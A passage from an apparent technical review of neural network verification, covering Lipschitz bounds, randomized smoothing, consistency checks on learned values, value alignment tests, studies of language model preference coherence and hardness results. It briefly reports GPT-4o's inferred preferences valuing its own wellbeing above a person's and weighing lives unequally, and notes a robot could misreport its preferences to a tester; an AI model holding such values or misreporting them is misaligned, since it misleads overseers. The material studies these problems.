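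On networks trained to read digits, Fazlyab and colleagues report that the limits nearly equaled the true constants. Computing time rises steeply with width. A hidden layer of 500 units took about 5 seconds, and one of 3,000 units took more than 12 minutes. A network with 500 layers of 100 units also took about 12 minutes, but only because the team split it into pieces of five layers and multiplied the results, which brings back some of the looseness of the product of norms. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the solver's main constraint into smaller ones with no loss of accuracy. Even with such improvements, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms.

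LipSDP uses Euclidean distance. Converting its constant to one that measures input changes by the largest change in any coordinate multiplies it by up to the square root of the number of inputs, or about 55 for an image of 3,072 numbers. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* mentions an extension that handles the largest coordinate change directly.

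One variant of LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues presented as the most accurate, turned out to be unsound. For every pair of ReLUs, it adds a condition that treats the difference between their inputs as if it passed through a ReLU of its own. This condition fails, for example, when the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −2 to −1. The outputs rise by 1 and 0, so the difference between the outputs changes although the difference between the inputs does not. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites published counterexamples and drops the pair conditions to avoid them. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) had already stated the theorem without these conditions. The times above come from a variant that never used pairs. The original set of multipliers still appears in *Lipschitz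 Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, so it is worth checking which version a tool implements.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Engineers can fix the Lipschitz constant before training instead of bounding it afterwards. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves all Euclidean distances and has a norm of 1. It stretches no direction more than another, which removes the main reason why the product of layer norms overestimates the constant. In the small network, the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and the product of the Euclidean layer norms, √2 · √2 = 2, is the exact constant for Euclidean distance.

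In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' image classifier, every component has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training. Each layer applies an absolute value instead of a ReLU to three quarters of its values and leaves the rest unchanged. The network shifts some of the values by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. After training, finding a safe radius takes one run of the network and a division.

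The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proved radius is at least a stated size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the results for two Euclidean radii were:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy / certified at radius 0.14 | Accuracy / certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
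| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, extra synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues (last row) trained a separate network for each radius, and increasing the radius from 0.14 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. These radii are small, since a barely visible change to every number in a small colour image measures 0.22.

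Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as an answer to the long-standing criticism that Lipschitz methods do not scale, and say its gains have not levelled off. Their evidence supports this for width. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement. At radius 0.14, the LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters is only half a point ahead of BRONet, though only BRONet used synthetic images.

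Adding parameters can even lower certified accuracy when training data is scarce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, quadrupling a network's size raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. A network of 512 million parameters, trained with added synthetic images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42.

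### Attention

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, a result that Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) credit to Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each position in the text. For each position, it multiplies the query with every key, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Since queries and keys both depend on the input, a small input change can alter the output more and more as the inputs grow.

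Three positions with one number each are enough to show this. Let the numbers be t, s and −s, and let query, key and value at each position all equal its number. The output at the first position is

(t·e^(t·t) + s·e^(t·s) − s·e^(−t·s)) / (e^(t·t) + e^(t·s) + e^(−t·s))

At t = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's slope with respect to t there is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. This slope exceeds any proposed L if s is large enough.

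If no number may exceed a limit B, attention has a constant again, but in this example it grows with B². Newhouse and colleagues therefore control the size of everything that goes into attention. They cap the weights after every training step. They also divide the products of queries and keys by the number of entries d in each vector, instead of the usual √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1. A transformer also normally adds each block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double a change. In a network with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues replace this sum with a weighted average, giving the input weight (N − 1)/N and the output weight 1/N.

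An unconstrained transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on web text, predicted the next token correctly 39.4% of the time. With a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of at most 10, accuracy fell to 21.2%. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and constraints so loose that the guaranteed constant rose to 10^264. With that constant, even a margin of 10 would give a safe radius of about 10^−263, so the proof is useless in practice.

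Newhouse and colleagues reply that the figure is probably far too pessimistic. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the network seems to operate far from the worst case. However, testing on a batch of text does not lower the proved constant. They calculated that constant by combining limits layer by layer, and left tighter methods such as LipSDP for later. They also concede that the limit rises quickly with depth unless the weights are held to norm 1, and suggest that progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global bound. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2.

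### Distance between embeddings and change of meaning

Even with a small constant, proofs about text have a problem that proofs about images do not. They use the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. But users can enter only whole tokens, and most points near an embedding correspond to no token. If the safe radius is smaller than the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding, the proof is correct but does not cover replacing that token with any other.

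A larger radius would not solve the problem, because closeness in embeddings does not track closeness in meaning. Changing "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg" barely alters the text, but a good medical model should change its answer, whereas it should keep the same answer for a paraphrase that replaces every word. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that Lipschitz bounds depend on distances between embeddings, while a language model is a function of strings. They also argue that a low Lipschitz constant forces attention to spread its weights, when many tasks need it to pick out a single position sharply. They cite earlier work for this and did not test it. The drop to 21.2% is consistent with their argument, but it could also come from the particular caps that Newhouse and colleagues used. Proofs that a text classifier withstands word substitutions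 have mostly used linear relaxation rather than Lipschitz bounds.

### Adding random noise

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, does not need the network's constant at all. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. The averaging makes the result change gradually, however steep the network itself is. Let p be the probability that the network returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as the input varies. The class keeps its majority while p is above 0.5, so dividing the margin by the constant gives

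safe radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, because with an unlucky sample the method can certify an input that is not robust. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 3.2σ. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the input harder to recognise.

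According to Hu and colleagues, the rate of false certificates is typically below 0.1%, and each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, so most evaluations have covered at most 1,000 images. They consider even this error rate unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute, though they are promoting a rival method. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture, including those with attention, as long as noise can be added to the input. But the guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, so anyone relying on it has to deploy that classifier and do the extra runs on every input.

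## Can it be proved that a network's values are consistent?

A test of consistency compares a network's outputs for logically connected inputs, even if they are far apart, while a test of robustness compares outputs for inputs that are close together. Testing whether a network's values are consistent first requires deciding what counts as its values.

The simplest way to represent a network's values is a score, a function U that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, score answers in this way. Another choice is a pairwise preference, a function g(p, q) that is positive if the network prefers option p and negative if it prefers q. A policy, which picks an action in every situation, may contain neither, but one can still ask which reward function its actions would maximise and treat that function as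 its values.

Four conditions on such values are precise enough to check:

| Condition | Requirement | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | g(p, q), g(q, r) and g(r, p) are never all positive | 3 |
| Antisymmetry | g(p, q) = −g(q, p) | 2 |
| Monotonicity | if p′ is p with more of something desirable, then U(p′) ≥ U(p) | 2 |
| Equivalence | if p and p′ count as equivalent, the verdict is the same | 2 |

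A language model that favours whichever option comes first breaks antisymmetry. The equivalence condition requires a person to declare which inputs are equivalent, such as the loan applicants in Bollig's fairness example.

### Joining copies of a network

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the term "hyperproperty" for a property that relates several runs of a network. Most verifiers are designed for one network and one input. To check a hyperproperty with them, one can place copies of the network side by side, as Katz and colleagues did for global robustness, and treat them as one larger network that takes all the inputs. The consistency condition then becomes an ordinary property of the larger network.

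One example is the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs between −1 and 1, whose output should not depend on the sign of x2. The joined network runs one copy on (x1, x2) and the other on (x1, −x2), and outputs the difference d between their results. The property to prove is that d is always 0. Each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so bounding the copies separately only proves that d lies between −2 and 2. The straight-line bounds of CROWN do no better here. Splitting into cases does prove the property. The four ReLUs have 16 combinations of active and inactive, but only four can occur, because the second copy's ReLUs receive the same two sums as the first copy's, in reverse order, and d is 0 in all four.

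Verifying joined copies of a network takes a lot of computation. Two copies of a network with 300 ReLUs have up to 2^600 cases, and a check for cycles requires three copies.

Proving monotonicity sometimes doesn't require a second copy of the network. A ReLU network's output never falls as an input rises if its slope in that input is never negative. In the four cases of the small network, the slopes in x1 are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so y is monotone in x1. The slope in x2 is −1 in one case, and y does fall from 1 to 0 as the input moves from (0, −1) to (0, 0).

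### Monotonicity and fairness in practice

The verification competition already includes monotonicity properties. Kaulen and colleagues describe NN4Sys, a benchmark of twelve networks used in computer systems. Four of them estimate how many records a database query will return, and six set the quality of a video stream. Some specifications for these ten require a larger output for a larger input. Another benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, has networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Its monotonicity properties are local, covering shifts of 5% to 20% from a chosen input. None of these networks makes value judgements, but the same formula would express the requirement that a hospital's triage score must not fall when a patient gets sicker.

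Athavale and colleagues checked fairness, a form of equivalence. Their property requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same decision whenever the network's confidence about one of them exceeds a threshold. Confidence is the highest probability in the network's softmax output. The threshold matters most when inputs may also differ slightly in other ways, as in their version of global robustness, because it exempts low-confidence inputs near a decision boundary.

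Their verifier, Marabou, could not handle softmax, so they replaced it with an approximation made of straight segments. They proved that for n classes this misjudges the confidence by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

where δ is the error of the segments. To establish the property above some confidence, the verifier has to prove it for the approximation from a threshold that is lower by this amount. With two classes only the 2δ remains, which was 0.01 in their experiments. With ten classes the first term alone is 0.5, so the method suits problems with few classes.

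They trained networks of up to 50 units on public datasets. One dataset is used to predict whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk. Another contains data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Data | Sensitive attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
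| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | broken | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | broken | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | broken | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The credit result is stronger than it looks because the threshold excludes almost nobody. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 0.5. A separate robustness check also found similar applicants who received different decisions, so the network didn't pass by giving everyone the same answer. The last COMPAS result is much weaker because it covers only decisions made with more than 99.9% confidence. A network that ignores gender can still treat men and women differently on average by relying on something that correlates with gender, such as occupation.

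### A preference cycle

A network that gives each option a single score cannot have cyclic preferences, so ruling them out doesn't require a verifier. Preferring a to b, b to c and c to a would require scores with U(a) > U(b) > U(c) > U(a), which is impossible. This holds for any weights, as do the limits on softmax outputs. A proof that such a reward model has no preference cycles therefore gives no information about what the model learned.

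Pairwise preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose each option has three desirable attributes, and g(p, q) clips each difference p − q to between −1 and 1, then adds the results. Clipping stops one extreme attribute from dominating a comparison, and a positive total means p is preferred to q. If a = (0, 1, 2), b = (1, 2, 0) and c = (2, 0, 1), then g(b, a), g(c, b) and g(a, c) all equal 1, so b is preferred to a, c to b, and a to c.

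| Comparison | Differences | After clipping | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against a | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| c against b | 1, −2, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| a against c | −2, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 1 |

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. An agent that acted on g could pay a small fee to swap a for b, another to swap b for c, and a third to swap c for a, and it would then hold a again with less money. Yet g is antisymmetric, and raising an attribute of p never lowers g(p, q), so checks of those two conditions would pass without detecting the cycle.

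If all attributes lie between 0 and 1, no difference exceeds 1 in size, so clipping has no effect. Then g(p, q) is the total of p's attributes minus the total of q's. The network behaves as if it had a single score, so cycles are impossible.

A verifier can find this proof. Clipping a number t is the same as computing ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) − 1, so g is a network with six ReLUs, and three joined copies have 18. For attributes between 0 and 1, t + 1 is never negative and t − 1 is never positive, so bound propagation can determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive without splitting into cases. Interval propagation then gives an upper bound of 9 on g(p, q) + g(q, r) + g(r, p), because each term can reach 3. CROWN's backward substitution cancels every attribute and gives an upper bound of exactly 0. A cycle would make all three terms positive and their sum greater than 0, so there is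 no cycle.

This verified region cannot extend to any wider range of attribute values. If attributes can go up to w, for any w between 1 and 2, the options (0, w/2, w), (w/2, w, 0) and (w, 0, w/2) form a cycle in which each option beats another by a margin of w − 1. With w = 1.1, the margin is 0.1. A tester who tried only options with attributes between 0 and 1 would never see a cycle, and might wrongly conclude that none exist.

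Three copies are also enough to rule out longer cycles if the verifier proves a slightly stronger condition: whenever p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, p is at least as good as r. Applying the condition repeatedly along a chain of any length shows that the last option cannot beat the first. The condition holds for g when all attributes lie between 0 and 1.

### Testing values against a person's

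In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) want to prove that a robot's values match a person's, which is a stronger claim than consistency. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. The main proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always maximises some reward function of its own. It also assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the tester knows the person's weights, w.

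Suppose a delivery robot can take a clear route in 5 minutes or a shortcut in 2 minutes that breaks a vase. The features are minutes and broken vases, and the person's weights are (−1, −10). The clear route scores −5 and the shortcut −12, so the clear route is right. Subtracting the shortcut's features from the clear route's gives (3, −1). To pass the test, the robot's weights w′ must have a positive dot product with this difference.

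- A robot with weights (−1, −4) gets −3 + 4 = 1 and passes. Its weights differ from the person's, but it makes the same choice.
- A robot with weights (−1, −2) gets −3 + 2 = −1 and fails. It would break the vase.
- A robot with weights (0, 0) gets 0 and fails too. It is indifferent, so it might do anything.

In a larger environment the test has one such comparison for each situation, each action that is best by the person's reward, and each action that is not. The features are then expected totals over the future, with later events discounted, assuming that the person's best policy takes over after the first action. Brown and colleagues collect the differences as the rows of a matrix Δ, and the test is

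Δw′ > 0

in every row. If it holds, every action that the person considers best also beats every other action by the robot's own reward, so a rational robot never picks a wrong one.

Failing the test does not prove misalignment. Suppose the person considers two actions equally good. A robot that takes one of them but ranks the other below a bad action will fail the test, even though it behaves perfectly.

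With k features, the tester can calculate the weights without reading them directly, by asking for the robot's reward in at most k suitable situations. Asking which of two sequences of events the robot prefers can also work. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The proof assumes the answers are true, so it does not cover a robot that misreports its preferences.

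Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch what the robot does and knows nothing else about it. A policy that acts partly at random may pass every check by luck. For example, one that errs in 1% of cases passes 100 independent checks about 37% of the time.

A pass also applies only to the environment tested. Suppose that in another house the clear route takes 8 minutes and the shortcut still takes 2. The difference is now (6, −1). The person still prefers the clear route, by −6 + 10 = 4, but the robot with weights (−1, −4) gets −2 and breaks the vase. Brown and colleagues have a test that covers every environment with the same situations and rewards in just two queries. But the tester must be able to build any test environment, and each query must reveal the robot's entire policy in one of them.

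In a driving simulation with simulated people, their best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. They name shared linear features as their biggest assumption. For language models, the proof's assumption of rationality is at least as doubtful, and rationality is itself a strong form of consistency.

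### How consistent are language models?

The evidence on language models comes from sampling. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders. Then they fitted a score with some random variation to each outcome:

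P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the score's variance, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The fit improved with model size. The largest models' preferences formed cycles in less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%.

That difference is large, but it does not prove that the values are consistent. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 100,000 cycles. The fitted scores cannot reveal these cycles, because outcomes ranked by a single score cannot form a cycle and the fitting method treats every deviation as noise. The evidence for consistency has to come from how well the scores predict choices that were not used to fit them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026)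 reports that similar scores predicted such choices with 94.4% accuracy on average across seven newer models, but it also finds a gap between these scores and how the models behave.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a score to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that the test should be whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, which gave 100 "ladders" of seven steps. A model then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If the model is consistent, a better step should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement, which is a monotonicity property, measured here on samples. The table gives the share of ladder-and-statement pairs with no reversals.

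| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Size did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so most of the reversals contradict the models' own rankings.

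The measure is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, even if the curve rises overall, as most did. But the measure is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, so part of its high score may reflect indifference to the steps rather than a careful ordering of them.

A model can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent dollar amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate in dollars what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights are priced at $300 and $350. The second is then the better deal by $50, so its price could rise by $50 before the person became indifferent between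 them. If the model instead estimates that the price could rise by $120, it still ranks the second flight first, but no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, mainly between valuations of single items and comparisons of two offers, and these persisted when they averaged over repeated questions.

For moral values, *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that several models preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time and conformity to stimulation 80% of the time, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. No single ranking fits these preferences, although they do not form a full cycle.

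Researchers also disagree about equivalence, meaning whether a model keeps the same preferences when the wording or context of a question changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long programming logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which a model is deployed reshapes its preferences. Such disagreements can persist because each experiment tests only some contexts.

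### Consistent values can be bad

If an evaluator has no cycles, is antisymmetric and treats equivalent inputs alike, reversing all its preferences produces another evaluator that passes the same three checks. These checks therefore can't distinguish an evaluator that prefers saving lives to ending them from one that prefers the opposite. A monotonicity check can, because it specifies which direction is better, but it does not fix the trade-offs. A score that gives one point per life saved and 1,000 points per dollar of profit increases with both, yet it ranks one dollar of profit above saving 999 lives.

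Mazeika and colleagues report a milder example. From GPT-4o's choices between short texts, they calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences when asked directly, but they could calculate these exchange rates only because its choices fit a score well enough. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues similarly warn in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that a robust model can still be heavily biased.

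Consistency could even make bad values more dangerous, since an agent whose preferences go round in circles is worse at pursuing any goal.

Consistency is still worth checking. People who disagree about what is right can agree that a verdict should not depend on which option comes first. A violation can also reveal an error without anyone knowing which values are correct. If the right preferences have no cycles, at least one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong. The counterexample gives developers a specific set of inputs to investigate.

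Consistency also determines how much a tester can learn from a limited number of answers. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trust requires values that are both reasonable and coherent, because otherwise an agent's choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next. For example, the delivery robot's answer about one vase helps a tester predict what it will do on many other routes only if the robot is rational, because only then does the answer limit what its weights can be.

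## Why can a frontier model not be verified in full?

Nobody has proved that a learned property of a frontier model holds for every prompt the model can receive, and no known method comes close. The main obstacles are that verification is computationally hard in the worst case, the number of possible prompts is enormous, bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and verifiers run out of memory.

### Hardness in the worst case

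Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables joined by "or". Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this example:

(A or B or B) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

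The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known method does this quickly for all formulas.

To build the network, give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and write "not a" as 1 − a. A clause whose three parts have the values p, q and r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With inputs of 0 or 1, the three clauses add up to 3 exactly when all of them are true.

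Inputs between 0 and 1 cause a problem. If every input is 1/2, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, whatever the formula is. Katz and colleagues had included a component to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let through every value from 0 to 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired it differently in a longer version of their paper.) The replacement by Sälzer and Lange is

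ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and negative for every value in between.

The result, y, is the sum of the clauses plus one such penalty per variable. In the example, y can never exceed 3, and it reaches 3 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, as when B and C are true and A and D are false. For a formula with c clauses, the property "y is always below c" holds exactly when no choice of true and false makes every clause true. A verifier that settled all such properties quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

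This network has one hidden layer, one output and only 11 ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so an output bound can be hard to prove even for these networks.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the original proof, which has to show that a "broken" result can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the evidence, without showing that its numbers could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing this list makes the network linear, so a linear solver can find a counterexample in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is limited to some fixed k, verification therefore takes polynomial time, since there are at most 2^k lists to try.

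If the complexity classes NP and co-NP are different, as most experts believe, then some properties that hold have no short proof in any proof system, and faster hardware or a better search would not change that.

### Narrow, quantized and smooth networks

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four units per layer. Their proof uses such a network to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

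The network stores the machine's whole memory in a few numbers. It writes each bit as a digit in base 4, using 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.86. A number that starts with the digit 1 is at most 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is above 3/4. This gap lets the network read the first bit even though ReLU networks cannot jump between values. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and encode nothing. The network uses one of its four values to flag these inputs as soon as it reads an invalid digit, so they cannot produce false counterexamples.

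Verification is even harder when the network runs repeatedly, with each output as the next input. If the number of runs is unlimited, verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of certification grows with depth, or with the number of steps, rather than with width.

A language model also runs repeatedly, because it adds each token it produces to its own input. But the undecidability result does not apply to it directly, because that result requires numbers with unlimited digits and an unlimited number of steps. A real model stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has a maximum text length.

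Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights and internal values to small integers, to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and is probably much larger.

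Transformers also use exponentials, in every softmax. For smooth functions such as tanh, which is built from exponentials, nobody has shown that an exact verification algorithm exists. Bournez and colleagues write that whether one exists depends on contested hypotheses. The usual workaround is to allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must then report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and no violation if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete, even with six units per layer.

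| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | NP-complete |
| ReLU network with four units per layer | NP-complete |
| The same, run repeatedly without limit | undecidable |
| Quantized network, properties about single bits | PSPACE-hard |
| Smooth functions such as tanh, exact | unknown whether decidable |
| Smooth functions, with a tolerance | NP-complete |

### The number of prompts

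A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Exhaustive testing is impractical even for much shorter prompts. At a million prompts per second, trying all prompts of three tokens would take about 32 years, and all prompts of four tokens about 3 million years.

This number alone does not make a proof infeasible, because verifiers do not try inputs one at a time. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image may go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, there are about 3^3,072, or 10^1466, possible images. Verifiers regularly prove that a network gives all of them the same label. This is possible because the images lie in a small box where the network behaves almost like a linear function.

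The embeddings of different tokens are scattered, so a box in embedding space large enough to include every token at every position would also include a vast number of points that correspond to no text. Bounds over such a box would be far too loose to prove anything. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but covering every prompt takes too many of them. Even if the 100,000 tokens fell into 10 groups, and a verifier could check each combination of groups in one step, covering all prompts of 1,000 tokens would take 10^1000 steps.

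The competition's benchmark for text, safeNLP, avoids this problem by verifying only a small part of the system. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides whether the sentence belongs to a certain class, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. Some of these counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces. The proofs start from the 30 numbers, so they do not cover the language model that computes them.

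### Bounds that loosen with depth

Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain how interval bounds lose precision using the two sums from the small network's first layer, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Applying this step twice gives 2·x1 and 2·x2, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. After 20 steps, the true range is −1,024 to 1,024, while the interval is about −1 million to 1 million. In general, interval width grows like ρ^k after k layers, where ρ is the long-run growth factor of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Here ρ is 2, although the true range grows by a factor of only √2 per layer on average.

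CROWN would give the exact range here, because there are no ReLUs. With ReLUs, it introduces some error. If a ReLU's input lies between −r and r, the upper line is r/2 too high when the input is 0, so the error is proportional to the width of the interval. Overestimating the range in one layer increases the errors in the next and leaves more ReLUs undecided there. These errors can compound over many layers.

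Better lines cannot remove this error completely. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues described a broad class of methods, including CROWN, that approximate each ReLU separately, and computed the best bounds the class could give. This took more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds were not much better than those of existing quick methods, and a large gap remained between what the bounds could prove and what attacks could break.

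Training cannot always make such bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues showed in *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) that ReLU networks can compute some very simple functions exactly, such as the larger of two inputs, but every network that does so has an input region on which even the tightest approximations of each neuron separately give a loose bound. Mirman, Baader and Vechev had earlier shown in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property that intervals cannot prove.

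These results limit how tight bounds computed in one pass can be. A verifier can always tighten these bounds by splitting the problem into cases or by bounding several ReLUs together, as it can for the small network. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, so the verifier again faces the problem's worst-case hardness.

### Memory

Graphics processors make bound propagation fast, but their memory is limited. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to overcome this limit by splitting the work between two processors, using techniques from large-model training.

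Their first technique splits both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds across processors. They tested it on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and just over a billion weights. Peak memory use was 26.8 gigabytes on one processor and 13.5 gigabytes per processor on two. In deeper networks, the final bounds become much looser because the technique replaces some of the CROWN bounds with intervals.

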